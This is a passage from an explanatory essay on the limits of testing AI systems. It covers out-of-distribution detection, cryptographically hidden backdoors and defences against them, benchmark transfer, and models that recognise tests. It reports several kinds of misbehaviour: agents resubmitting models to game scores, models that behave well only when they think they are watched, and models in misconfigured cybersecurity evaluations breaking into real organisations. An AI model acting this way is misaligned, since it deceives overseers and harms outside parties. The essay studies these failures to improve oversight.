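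Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general when these may overlap with familiar ones. For example, a control system may often receive the command "open valve 3" in normal operation, but might also receive it in a kind of emergency that never occurred in training. If such emergencies are rare, the detector should treat the command as familiar, and if they are common, it should raise an alarm. The training data contain no such emergencies, so the detector can't learn from them how common the emergencies will be.

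Detection can be impossible even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that when there is no overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks, a standard type, can succeed if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs of limited size do form a finite set, so one could in principle list every familiar input and flag the rest. But the list of familiar photographs alone would be too long for anyone to collect, so this guarantee has little practical value without further restrictions.

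Detection can succeed if developers need to handle only a limited number of familiar distributions and these satisfy a compatibility condition. The theory also supports detection when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, and that different situations require different algorithms. A safety engineer could use a detector that relies on these restrictions to catch a camera fault that turns the picture green, but it would be less dependable against a thief who leaves a perfect picture of the diamond.

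### Flaws that someone has hidden

Tests can also miss a failure because somebody has hidden it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but the sample will miss bad behaviour on very rare inputs. A dishonest company could include a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing an application.

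Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can add a hidden backdoor to any classifier. Running the classifier won't reveal the backdoor, because without the key nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. For some simple types of network, even an examiner with all the parameters and training data can't efficiently distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one.

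The obstacle here is limited computing power, rather than the missing information in the no-free-lunch theorems. That limit is a better reason than Arvan's count of functions to doubt that inspection will always work.

These proofs have limits. They concern flaws planted deliberately, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces flaws so well hidden. The result about full inspection covers networks far simpler than a language model. Customers can also defend themselves in some ways without finding the backdoor. They can demand proof that the company followed a standard training procedure, including in its use of random numbers. They can also add random noise to each input, although this works only if they know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs.

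*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a four-step game in which the defender has a better chance.

1. The attacker chooses an original function from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from this distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs.
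4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be picked at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Otherwise the attacker could create an indistinguishable pair by starting with a function that has a flaw at the trigger and "altering" it by moving the flaw elsewhere. The defender would see a function with one flaw either way and could only guess whether it had been altered.

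With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them and compares the two on the suspect input. The defender repeats this several times with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote. A backdoor that affects very few inputs is hard to find with random tests, but its rarity helps this defence because the backdoor will rarely show up in the random samples, so the newly learned functions will usually give the original answer.

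A defender with realistic computing power can do the same for any class that a fast algorithm can learn. Small decision trees have an even quicker defence when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 branches and disagree on at most one input in 2^60. If the trigger passes through a questions in the original tree and b in the altered one, the trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions. These inputs make up at least a 2^−(a+b) share of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60, and at least one of the two branches has 30 or more questions. A random input reaches such a long branch in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore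 flag any input that reaches a branch of 30 or more questions and will almost never be wrong.

Not every class has such a defence. Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can reliably win when the class contains all logical circuits of moderate size. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof, but could well produce a network that is hard to understand in a looser sense.

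They study backdoors as an analogy for scheming, but the analogy is imperfect because nobody picks a schemer's trigger at random. They find defences based on learning unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the scheming. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the check on decision trees does. Developers would also have the whole training history, which the defender in the game lacks.

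The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) rules out one way of hiding a backdoor. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for any efficient learner to recognise. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

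The proof doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because the dishonest trainer in their paper controls more than the labels. It assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko points out that getting such examples is a separate problem, which an attacker can make harder by using a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one in a million inputs, a defender who runs only 3,000 random tests will usually find no examples.

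### Whether good results carry over in practice

None of these theorems establishes how often a good result in one setting is matched by a good result in another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured this for image models by comparing each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data, such as new versions of standard image collections, satellite photographs and pictures of wildlife. The two were strongly correlated across different architectures, training set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including images of tissue and some artificial distortions.

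A strong correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones helps a developer choose between models, but doesn't mean that accuracy stays the same. For example, one model might score 95% on familiar images and 80% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 70%. The first model is better in both settings, but both models' error rates at least triple on the shifted images.

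The correlation can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when models memorise wrongly labelled examples and the data contain irrelevant features, higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on shifted data. A developer who picked the model with the best test score would then tend to pick one that performs badly in use.

More recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme. The researchers used AI agents to design safety training methods for small language models. The agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, they tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks without significantly reducing its general abilities.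 The researchers kept another benchmark secret from the agents.

A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 60% to 70% would score a quarter. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

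For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on the secret benchmark. The researchers then selected a method for each problem, partly by its result on that benchmark, and found that the improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also tested the models with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and found improvements for almost every problem and length of conversation. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. This resembles the video game in which a few levels with the coin in a new place determined what the agent learned. Using several different benchmarks rules out more of the unwanted rules that would score well on any one of them.

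These measurements are hard to reconcile with the uniform average, under which success in one setting is no evidence of success in the next. If each secret benchmark result had been equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of all ten improving would have been 1 in 1,024. The correlations among image models are further evidence that related tasks share structure that training can exploit. The effects of harmful training can also carry over, as in the experiments where training on examples of insecure code made a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations.

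However, refuting the uniform average falls far short of showing that a model is safe. The secret benchmarks tested the same known problems as the public ones, and a model can improve on them and still fail often. Chen and colleagues note that all their evaluations are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

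They also applied the approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 raised the early version's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is weaker evidence of transfer, because the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself.

The study also shows how repeated testing can distort a result. The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model so that random variation might give it a higher score. None of these became the reported method for any problem. But the researchers acknowledge that even without cheating, the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards, for the same reason that testing 20 versions of a system and releasing one that passes is misleading.

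*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a problem that such safeguards would not catch. Much safety research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to judge. AI agents could do this work in good faith and still make systematic errors that neither they nor their human colleagues notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a new model is safe. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks partly to avoid this difficulty, so their success doesn't show how to deal with it.

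### When a model can recognise a test

A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would also be likely to do well on secret benchmarks. A perfect score can't distinguish such a model from one that always behaves well, just as the eight checked scenarios couldn't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. Adding more benchmarks that the model can recognise as tests doesn't help.

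Suppose a model recognises 2,700 of 3,000 tests as tests and would behave well in those whatever it does elsewhere. Only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The 1% limit also assumes that the 300 are a fair sample of use. If the model misbehaves only when it is certain that nobody is testing it, and no test makes it certain of that, the 3,000 results put no limit on how often it fails when it is certain.

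OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often a model recognises tests. In their work on Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise them. Both precautions depend on detecting recognition, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that misconfigured tests gave models internet access they had been told they lacked, and that in six runs the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package. Another recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while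 a third stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these incidents were not a controlled comparison of the models.

The company found the six runs by reviewing 141,006. If it had checked a random sample of 3,000, it would have had about an 88% chance of missing all of them.
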